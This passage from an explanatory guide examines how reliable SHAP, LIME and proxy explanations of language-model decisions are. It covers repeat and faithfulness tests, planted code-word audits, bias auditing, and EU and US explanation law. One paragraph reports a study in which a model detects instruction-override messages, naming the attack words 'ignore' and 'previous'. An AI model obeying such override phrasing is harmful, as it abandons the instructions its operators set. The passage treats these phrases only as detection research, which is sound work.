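Fidelity also varies by subject. Explanations of Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89% of the time on perturbed film-review sentences, but only 59% of the time on high-school chemistry questions, or 73% on the chemistry questions that both models answered alike. LIME explanations of the Qwen and Llama models predicted those models' own answers to the chemistry questions 86% to 90% of the time. If GPT-4o's own explanations did about as well, Qwen 7B would fail the 90% requirement in chemistry. A proxy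 that passes on a broad mix of tasks may do badly on one of them, so a company should run the first check on its own messages.

Proxy explanations work well for improving prompts. Liu and colleagues used them to choose which worked examples to cut from a chemistry prompt while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. They could remove 41% of the examples using the proxy's explanations, 49% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 29% by choosing at random. A misleading explanation does little harm here, because the user checks the shortened prompt on GPT-4o before adopting it.

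Using a proxy to explain a decision to a customer is riskier, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a proxy scores every message with "please call me back" at 0.90 and every message without it at 0.10. It labels the full outage message "urgent", as the company's model does, so the message passes the second check. But the proxy's Shapley values are 0 for the phrase about the payment page and 0.80 for the callback request. The company would give the customer a reason that had little to do with the decision. The first check would probably reject a proxy this bad, but it relies on averages, so passing it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation for any one message. A proxy also never receives the hidden instructions that the provider adds to the expensive model's input.

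In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple four-factor formula, so the correct ranking of the factors was known. Li then trained five models, all of which predicted the scores with low error, and used SHAP to explain them. In the formula, credit utilization matters slightly more than past delinquencies (25 against 24). For two of the models, a support vector machine and a convolutional neural network, SHAP reversed that order. The reversal is minor because the two factors are so close, but it occurred even though the formula has no interactions.

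A company can still use a proxy to find candidate phrases. If the proxy picks out three, the company can delete each in turn and send the three edited messages and the original to the expensive model. At 1.4 cents per call, the four calls cost 5.6 cents.

### A repeat test

The following test needs only ordinary access to a hosted model. At the prices used above, it costs about $140 with 300-token answers or $80 with one-token labels.

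1. Write down the claim that the explanation will make, such as "the phrase about the payment page counted most". Fix the method, parts, removal rule, score and number of perturbed prompts.
2. Run the explanation five times on one day and five times a week later. Draw new perturbed prompts for each run (or score every copy if there are ten parts or fewer), send them in random order and don't reuse stored answers.
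3. Before and after each set of five runs, test whether the model has changed, using the "x" prompt if log-probabilities are available and a fixed set of short prompts if not.
4. The explanation passes if the claim holds in all ten runs and the tests find no change in the model.

Requiring a claim to hold in all ten runs is demanding, but passing supports only a moderate conclusion. A claim that held in fewer than 74% of runs in the long term would pass less than 5% of the time. In the outage example, with 1,000 yes-or-no answers per run, "A counted most" would pass almost every time. "B made the message more urgent" is true on average but would pass only about one time in five, so the company should leave it out of the explanation or pay for more answers.

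If the claim fails, a few further comparisons can identify the cause.

| Comparison | Likely cause if the claim changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Send one run's perturbed prompts again on the same day | Random answers | More answers per run, or log-probabilities |
| Draw new perturbed prompts, if the old ones gave the same result when sent again | Too few perturbed prompts | More copies, or fewer and larger parts |
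| Compare the first five runs with the last five | A changed model, especially if the tests in step 3 agree | Date the explanation and recompute it |
| Apply another method's weights to the saved scores | Choice of method | Choose the method that fits the question, and name it |

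## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can pass the ten-run repeat test and still be wrong. For example, a program that always credits the longest phrase in a message would pass regardless of what the model does. The company therefore needs separate evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

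### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests edit the input and check whether the highest-ranked parts have the largest effect. Let $N$ be all the parts of the input and $T_k$ the $k$ parts that the explanation ranks highest. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, established two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = v(N)-v(T_k)$$

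Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when the top parts are removed, so it should be large. Sufficiency is how far it drops when only the top parts remain, so it should be small. Some papers use the opposite convention. Rezaee and colleagues, for example, measure how much of the original answer remains, so they look for high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

Deletion and insertion curves repeat the edit for every $k$. Deletion starts from the full message and removes parts in order of importance, while insertion starts from the baseline and adds them in the same order. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, a good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. A small area under the first curve and a large area under the second are therefore good signs. If $v_k$ is the score after $k$ of $M$ steps, the area is

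$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\frac{v_k+v_{k+1}}{2}$$

For the outage message, the Shapley values rank the phrases A, C, B. Deleting them in that order takes the score from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the area under the curve is 0.30. The table compares this ranking with two others.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, top phrase | Sufficiency, top phrase | Deletion area | Insertion area |
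|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| B, C, A | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The order A, C, B does best on all four measures. But the measures depend only on the order of the phrases, so the Shapley values and both sets of LIME coefficients get identical results. If the company tells a customer that phrase A accounts for 77% of the difference, these tests provide no evidence for that figure.

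Sarpong and Commey describe a measure that does use the sizes, by checking whether they add up as local accuracy requires. SHAP passes automatically, but an explanation that gave each of the three phrases a third of the 0.80 would pass too.

### The test makes the same edits as the method

SHAP, LIME and deletion tests all send the model messages with words removed, so a word can get credit because deleting it damages the sentence. If SHAP credits "is" in "the payment page is down" for that reason, removing "is" in a deletion test will produce the same drop in the score and confirm the explanation. This agreement suggests how the model treats damaged messages, but it is weak evidence that "is" was a reason for labelling the intact message "urgent".

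*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that such tests mainly measure how closely the explanation method resembles the test, and that LIME resembles them closely enough to skew the results. In the extreme case, the company could try all six rankings of its three phrases and report the one with the best insertion and deletion areas. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) similarly optimises image attributions for these areas, so a good result on them shows that the optimisation worked.

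Image researchers have also found that wrong explanations can score highly. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution that can outperform leading methods on existing measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even blank black inputs can make an image model highly confident. A high insertion score therefore shows that the retained parts are enough to produce the answer along one particular sequence of edits, but the model may have reached its original answer differently.

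One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model so that the edited inputs no longer differ from its training data, while another, ROAD, fills in the deleted regions. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the work on ROAD also showed that the shape of a deleted region can itself reveal the answer. Customers can't retrain a hosted model, but they can fill in deleted regions, although the result then depends on what they fill them with.

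Tests can also favour explanations for an irrelevant reason, such as how much text they leave in place. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that blanks words at random, using each word's importance score as its chance of being kept. In a 100-word prompt, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60 words, and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20. The first method may do better on sufficiency only because it keeps more of the prompt. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. In their experiments with Llama and Mistral models, no method then dominated on sufficiency.

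One test blanks the vectors that represent words inside the model, which a customer can't do with a hosted model. But the customer can compare removing the explanation's top three phrases with removing three random phrases, which controls for the amount of text removed. The customer can also test with a different kind of edit from the one used to produce the explanation, such as rewriting phrases instead of deleting them. If both kinds of edit give the same result, it is less likely to come from damage done by either one.

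### Planting a cause

A more convincing approach is to create a case in which the right answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checks the tests themselves this way. It edits models so that the faithful explanation is known, then counts how often a test scores that explanation higher than an unfaithful one. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, a good test should score that reason higher than one about her album sales.

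In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe a film-review classifier for which one gradient method ranked the word "eastwood" highest and LIME ranked it lowest, with no way to tell which was right. They therefore tested attribution methods by inserting artificial tokens into training texts and making those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token was enough to determine the label. In the others, a token counted only if a second token was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

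The planted token is the correct explanation only if the model uses it, so Bastings and colleagues ran two checks. Models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The researchers then measured the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, while a method others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

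Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check an attribution by changing the features it identifies as important. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of adjusting those features directly. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.256 with the measured effects. For whether a feature pushed the output up or down, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results concern internal features, so they don't show how well SHAP would do on phrases in a prompt.

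### When either phrase is enough

Planted rules can also involve combinations of phrases, which some methods handle much better than others. For example, a message might report both a broken payment page and a failed checkout. An OR rule raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.05 to 0.95 if either or both phrases appear, while an AND rule raises it only if both appear.

| | OR rule | AND rule |
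|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First phrase only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second phrase only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both phrases | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Drop when one phrase is removed | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each phrase | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under the OR rule, removing either phrase alone doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.90. A reader who saw only the single-phrase results would conclude that neither phrase mattered. With Shapley values, the first phrase added raises the probability by 0.90 and the second adds nothing, so each phrase averages 0.45 over the two orders. Under the AND rule, the second phrase added raises the probability by 0.90, and each phrase again averages 0.45.

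The zeros correctly show the customer that deleting either phrase alone would have changed nothing. Under the OR rule, comprehensiveness for the top phrase also fails to distinguish these phrases from an irrelevant third phrase, because it is zero for either phrase and would be zero for the third.

To distinguish the two rules, the company can calculate the interaction between the phrases:

$$I = v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

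This gives −0.90 for the OR rule and +0.90 for the AND rule. A negative interaction means that the phrases substitute for each other, and a positive one means that each depends on the other for its effect.

### The decision-model audit

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted rules of this kind in a model's instructions, which requires no training. The audit covers decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. TypeSafe AI released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026, and other companies soon followed with open-weight models. Delaunay ran five of the open-weight models on his own hardware, where repeating a request gave exactly the same probabilities. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

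| Model | Developer | Planted rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | Together AI | 33.7% |
| Tev1-4B | Together AI | 91.3% |
| Nimble-9B | Bespoke Labs | 94.2% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | Cloudflare | 88.4% |
| Clef-27B | Cloudflare | 96.5% |

Each of the 86 cases contains a routine clinical note that the model would normally give a less than 2% probability of needing immediate care. The model is instructed to classify the note as immediate if it contains certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". These words have no medical meaning, so only the instruction should lead the model to treat them as urgent. Delaunay asked about each note twice, once as a choice between three levels of urgency and once as a true-or-false question, for a total of 172 evaluations per model.

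He then applied four attribution methods to cases where the model had followed the rule. The percentages are the share of true code words that each method ranked in its top k, where k is the number of code words. The last column is Kernel SHAP with log-odds instead of probability as the score.

| Planted rule | Cases | Leave one out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
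| One code word | 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word, in capitals | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 16 | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 12 | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 16 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| One code word and a decoy | 18 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kernel SHAP found every code word under every rule. Leaving out one word at a time did worse under the OR rules, as expected from the worked example. It didn't fail completely because removing one of two code words still moved the probability slightly, within a range of 0.97 to 0.999. With three code words, LIME found 57% of them, which is weak because a random ranking found 40%. Kernel SHAP ranked the code words perfectly, but with three code words it still gave 19% of its positive credit to other words.

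Delaunay's attribution results cover four models and omit Clef-27B. He says they include every case in which the model followed the rule, but his counts total 148 evaluations, while the percentages above work out to 529 for those four models, so the recovery rates may come from a subset. The results also exclude cases in which the model ignored the rule, so they don't show what an attribution would look like for a model that follows an instruction unreliably.

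### Scoring in log-odds

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant warning signs lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.943, a drop of only 0.046, but lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. Converting to log-odds needs no additional queries, because it uses the same probabilities.

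It made almost no difference to the search for individual code words, but it helped identify how they combined. Delaunay calculated interactions between the top words and checked whether these revealed the right pairs and the right kind of rule.

| Planted rule | Rule identified from probabilities | Rule identified from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 89% |
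| Both of two words | 100% | 92% |

Log-odds made the AND results slightly worse because they also magnify tiny fluctuations near zero. A company testing whether two phrases are interchangeable should therefore try log-odds, but plain probabilities are enough for an AND rule.

### From planted rules to ordinary text

Delaunay also tested the methods on ordinary inputs, where the right answer is unknown. The figures below are for Tev1-0.8B on the task of judging whether one sentence in a pair implies the other.

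| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, words deleted | Comprehensiveness, words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.320 | 0.790 | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.238 | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.197 | 0.774 | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Kernel SHAP, log-odds | 0.196 | 0.740 | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| Random ranking | 0.510 | 0.493 | 0.195 | 0.297 |

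Leaving out one word at a time scores worst of the non-random methods on the deletion test and best on the insertion test. Masking random words lowers the probability by 0.297, compared with 0.195 for deleting them, which suggests that the mask symbol itself disturbs the model. As a result, Kernel SHAP's lead over a random ranking shrinks from 0.463 with deletion to 0.287 with masking.

Log-odds scoring illustrates circularity because the method did better on the scale it uses itself. Across the four models, it significantly outperformed ordinary Kernel SHAP when Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in log-odds, but the two were statistically indistinguishable when he measured it in probabilities.

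The near-perfect recovery of code words did not carry over to realistic attacks on a model. Delaunay had Clef-Flash-9B detect messages that try to override a model's instructions, then measured what share of the top-ranked words were typical attack words such as "ignore" and "previous". The share was 33% for leaving out one word, 23% for Kernel SHAP in log-odds and 9% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. Attack words are a less certain standard than planted code words, since the model may have detected some attacks by other means. Still, the methods ranked in the opposite order to the one the OR rules would suggest.

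### Testing a model that writes free text

Decision models are nearly ideal for SHAP and LIME because they return exact probabilities and repeat them exactly. A hosted model that writes replies does neither, and it is slower. Delaunay estimates that an explanation with 512 altered copies takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models, but 4 to 41 minutes on Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, when it writes structured answers or reasons first. His recovery rates are therefore better treated as an optimistic reference point for such models than as an estimate.

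Log-odds scoring is also unsuitable when the company has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. If 19 of 20 answers agree, the log-odds are 2.9. If all 20 agree, the log-odds are infinite. Delaunay caps probabilities at 0.9999, which would limit the log-odds to 9.2, but a single different answer would still move the score by more than 6.

Deletion tests are also harder to interpret when the model writes free text. Rezaee and colleagues observe that a model can write plausible text from memory after the relevant sentences are deleted from its prompt. If the company deletes the facts about a famous person from a prompt and the model's biography of that person barely changes, the deleted sentences may have been unimportant, or the model may have supplied the facts from memory. Testing with a code word that has an arbitrary effect avoids this problem, because the model can't supply that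 connection from memory.

The company can plant one in its own instructions with the following test.

1. Add a rule with an easily checked result, such as "if the message contains 'velvet' or 'cobalt', offer a call on Thursday". The score is the share of replies that offer the call.
2. Send 30 messages that contain a code word, and the same messages without the rule. If every reply offers the call with the rule, the true rate is above 90% with 95% confidence. Without the rule, the code words should make no difference.
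3. Explain ten messages that contain both code words, using exactly the parts, removal rule and number of queries planned for real explanations.
4. Check whether both code words come first in each explanation, and how much credit goes to the other phrases.

Step 3 costs $140 at the earlier figure of $14 per explanation. If all ten explanations find both words, the method probably finds them more than 74% of the time. This result applies to explicit rules with conspicuous triggers. A habit learned in training, such as responding differently to a polite tone, may depend on many words and be much harder to find. A failure is more informative, because a set-up that misses "velvet" is unlikely to find anything subtler.

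### Large attributions and changed decisions

The planted-rule tests check whether an explanation finds the right words in one message. An equality officer may have thousands of decisions and want to use attributions to choose which ones to investigate. A natural approach is to look for decisions in which the protected features, such as sex or race, received a large share of the credit:

$$\text{protected share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in P}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

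where $P$ is the set of protected features. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this approach and found that it did worse than chance.

Barach trained a logistic regression on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Despite the paper's title, the data contain no hiring decisions, so he treated a positive prediction as advancing a job applicant. The features included sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. For each of 14,653 test records, he set these protected features to the values of the advantaged groups and scored the record again. The decision switched between "advance" and "reject" for 8.0% of the records.

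He then measured how well different signals separated the changed decisions from the rest, using the probability that a changed decision ranks above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Protected share of the attribution | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Change in score when the protected features change | 0.963 |

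The protected share fails because it ignores the threshold. In the invented example below, applicants need a score of 50 to advance, and each applicant's score is a base of 30 plus the contributions.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of qualifications | −2 | +22 |
| Contribution of protected features | −8 | −4 |
| Score | 20 | 48 |
| Protected share | 80% | 15% |
| Score without the protected contribution | 28 | 52 |

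The officer would investigate Applicant 1 first, but only Applicant 2's result depended on the protected features.

The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because Barach used the same change in score to define which decisions had changed. On a second dataset, COMPAS, which concerns reoffending and has only one protected feature, the result was 1.000, which Barach says was expected. This doesn't make the protected share any more useful, and an officer who wants to find decisions that would have gone differently should not rank them by it.

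One of Barach's worked cases also shows that querying the model directly can measure an effect more accurately than an itemised explanation does. In two queries to the real model, changing one applicant's protected features raised the score from 28.1 to 66.3, or about 38 points. The explanation, which comes from a linear model fitted to the scores, lists −9.83 for sex, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race, or 21.5 points in total. Barach acknowledges that a linear explanation can understate effects in a strongly non-linear model.

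### Who should run the tests

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite published work showing that a model's owner can make SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless even though the model discriminates. A reassuring explanation from the owner is therefore weak evidence in a dispute, even if repeated runs produce the same explanation. If the owner's explanation reveals that the model relies on a forbidden feature, it is stronger evidence, because the owner had a reason to hide this.

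Who should run the tests depends on what is at stake. The company can run its own when it wants to improve its instructions, because it has no reason to skew the results. If a customer accuses it of discrimination, both the company and the firm that owns the model have an interest in the outcome, so someone whom neither firm controls should run the tests. That person should choose the test messages, send them through the service that customers actually use, and keep the individual answers so that others can recalculate the results.

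An independent tester still needs the company's instructions and a sample of real messages, because testing the model alone would leave out part of what produced the decision. Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can run tests that involve retraining or internal features. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify a model's fairness, whoever runs them. For a discrimination complaint, the tester should therefore start by changing the protected feature and comparing the decisions. At 1.4 cents per query, the 600-query nationality test described earlier would cost $8.40.

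## Giving reasons to people who rely on a decision or are affected by it

Even if the company's explanation of the "urgent" label passes the repeat test and the same set-up finds both planted code words, a list of phrases with numbers beside them may not help the engineer on call or the customer whose message had to wait. The engineer has to decide whether to drop other work and wants to know whether the model has made a mistake, while the customer wants to know whether there are grounds for a complaint.

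### Professionals who act on an output

The engineer can accept the model's label or overturn it. If the model is right with probability $p$, and she accepts a share $a$ of its correct labels and overturns a share $r$ of its wrong ones, her own accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)r$$

Someone who can overrule a model's labels is more accurate than the model alone only if $(1-p)r > p(1-a)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong labels the person corrects, and $a$ is the share of correct labels the person accepts. If the model is right 80% of the time and the person overturns 10% of its correct labels, they have to correct more than 40% of the wrong ones.

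The original LIME paper includes an early test of whether attributions help people notice a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the flaw was easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations.

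Evidence from working decisions is less encouraging. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which had an accuracy of 0.8. They also took longer when they had its help. Because the accuracy comparison is with the AI alone, it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, and the study covers only one kind of judgement.

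To isolate that effect, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. It recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust, and concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. These invented figures show why overall accuracy isn't enough either.

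| | Label only | Label and attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong labels overturned | 50% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |

The attribution doesn't change accuracy, but the engineer now accepts 70% of the model's mistakes instead of 50%. If a missed outage does more harm than a false alarm, she is worse off with the attribution, even though she may feel more confident.

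The company would have to measure the effect size for its own staff, because neither the wolf experiment nor the tutoring comparison provides one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of mistakes that staff overturn, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 90 wrong labels in each condition. If one label in five is wrong, that means about 450 messages per condition. Adding extra mistakes would shorten the test, but staff who see more errors than usual may become more suspicious than they are at work.

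### Attributions mistaken for facts about customers

A manager might also read the company's attributions as market research, and academics do something similar. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked at more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of those 150, 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used it to infer what makes hotel guests satisfied.

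These papers treat an attribution as a marginal effect, which is how much an outcome changes with one feature when the others stay the same. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the marginal effect, $x_j$ is this customer's value and $\bar x_j$ is the average. The SHAP value therefore mixes the effect of the feature with how unusual the customer is. Take a hotel guest who gives these ratings out of ten:

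| | Effect of one extra point on satisfaction | Guest's rating | Average rating | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Wi-Fi | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | +1.5 |

A manager who takes the last column as advice will wrongly conclude that Wi-Fi matters more than cleanliness, and perhaps that cleanliness puts guests off. Averaging the sizes of the SHAP values over all guests removes the signs, but a feature that every guest rates about the same will still look unimportant.

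Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which the true relationship was linear. The explanations typically failed to match the marginal effects, even in sign, including when the model predicted well and the features were independent. The match got worse as they added features. Dividing each SHAP value by $x_j-\bar x_j$ helps (in the hotel example, it recovers the 0.5 and the 0.3 exactly), but it fails for a guest whose rating is average, because the SHAP value and the difference are then both zero. Combining SHAP with LIME didn't help. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses about data and then test those hypotheses by other means. Even a correct marginal effect is only descriptive and doesn't prove that cleaner rooms would make guests happier.

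The models in the business papers had at least learned from the data in question, but a hosted language model may never have been trained on any record of the company's customers. If it rates a customer as likely to leave because the message contains "cancel", the attribution shows only how the word affects the rating. The company would need its own records to find out whether customers who write that word do leave. Similarly, the Bank of England economists could compare GPT-3.5-turbo with human respondents only because they also had evidence about the humans.

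### Rights in the European Union

The customer with the outage message probably has no legal right to an explanation, because a late reply rarely has serious enough consequences, though a refused loan often does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

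The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

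The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the requirement. The firm must explain the processing even if it is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result, but the judgment doesn't make this compulsory.

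The Court also ruled that a firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a blanket rule that trade secrets override the right. A lender that uses a hosted model may be unable to hand over hidden instructions because it has never seen them, in which case what it can explain will depend partly on what the provider tells it.

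Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes after reading a model's output. In the consolidated text of July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets this to mean that Article 86 never applies when the GDPR right does.

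Consumer credit has a more specific rule, Article 18(8) of the recast Consumer Credit Directive (as reproduced on Lawplayer). It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it still applies when a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, its logic and its risks. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that applicants can also ask the lender to review the decision, and gives 20 November 2026 as the date from which the directive's provisions apply.

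### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The lender sends an adverse-action notice, which must either state the specific reasons or tell applicants of their right to request them within 60 days, according to text quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Under a provision quoted in the forum thread *Reg B Adverse Action*, the lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

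Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

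The commentary also accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, and one of them gives the same numbers as SHAP for a simple scorecard. If the total score is a sum of points $s_j(x_j)$, one for each factor, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants:

$$\bar s_j-s_j(x_j)=-\phi_j$$

The right-hand side is the SHAP value with its sign reversed, with all applicants as the baseline. Another accepted method uses applicants who only just passed as the baseline instead. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. The match with SHAP holds because each factor's points don't depend on the other factors, which a lender can't assume of a language model.

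In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices (Federal Register, 2025), but the duty to give reasons remains. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the use of sample forms. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB won't enforce or rely on either circular during its review. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB had described the notices as a way to detect discrimination and to help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

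A later rule may limit what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. According to its summary, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* rule changes the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that the rule removes all references to disparate impact and took effect on 21 July 2026. The firm adds that courts may disagree with the CFPB's interpretation.

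### One refused loan, three reasons

Suppose a lender sends loan applications to a hosted model and approves those for which the model gives "approve" a probability above 0.50. The lender instructs the model to refuse anyone whose total loan repayments would exceed 40% of income. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, already repays €600, and wants a loan that would add €250. The total of €850 is 42.5% of income, and the model refuses. The applicant has also been in the same job for only five months.

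To compute SHAP values, the lender replaces each fact with a typical one. A typical applicant earns €2,500, already repays €400, asks for a loan that would add €150 to that, and has had the same job for four years.

| Versions of the application | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| Repayments within the limit, four years in the job | 0.90 |
| Repayments within the limit, five months in the job | 0.60 |
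| Repayments over the limit, either length of time | 0.10 |

Replacing any one of the three amounts with its typical value brings the repayments within the limit. The time in the job lowers the probability by 0.30, unless all three amounts are already in place, in which case it changes nothing. In a random order, the job comes last of the four facts a quarter of the time, so its Shapley value is −0.30 × ¾ = −0.225. The other three share the remaining −0.575 equally, at about −0.192 each. If the lender turns these into percentages, its letter might say:

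> The main factors were your time in your current job (28%), your income (24%), your existing repayments (24%) and the repayments on the new loan (24%).

The applicant can understand the whole letter and still wrongly conclude that they should wait until the job looks more secure. With four years in the job, the probability would still be 0.10. The applicant also has little to contest, because the letter doesn't mention the limit and correcting the top-ranked fact would change nothing.

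The lender could instead try changes to the application until one reverses the result, and write:

> If your existing repayments had been €550 a month instead of €600, we would have approved the loan.

This is easier to use. An applicant who has just paid off a loan can send proof, and someone with savings may be able to pay one down. But an income of €2,125 would also have been enough, as would new repayments of €200, and the lender chooses which of these to mention. If it mentions only the income, the applicant may never think of borrowing less. The letter also omits the 40% limit, so the applicant can't ask whether the limit is reasonable or whether others had to meet it. The lender should run the edited application through the model more than once, since its score of 0.60 is in the range where hosted models' probabilities vary noticeably.

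The third version gives the rule:

> Your repayments would come to €850 a month, which is 42.5% of your income of €2,000. Our limit is 40%.

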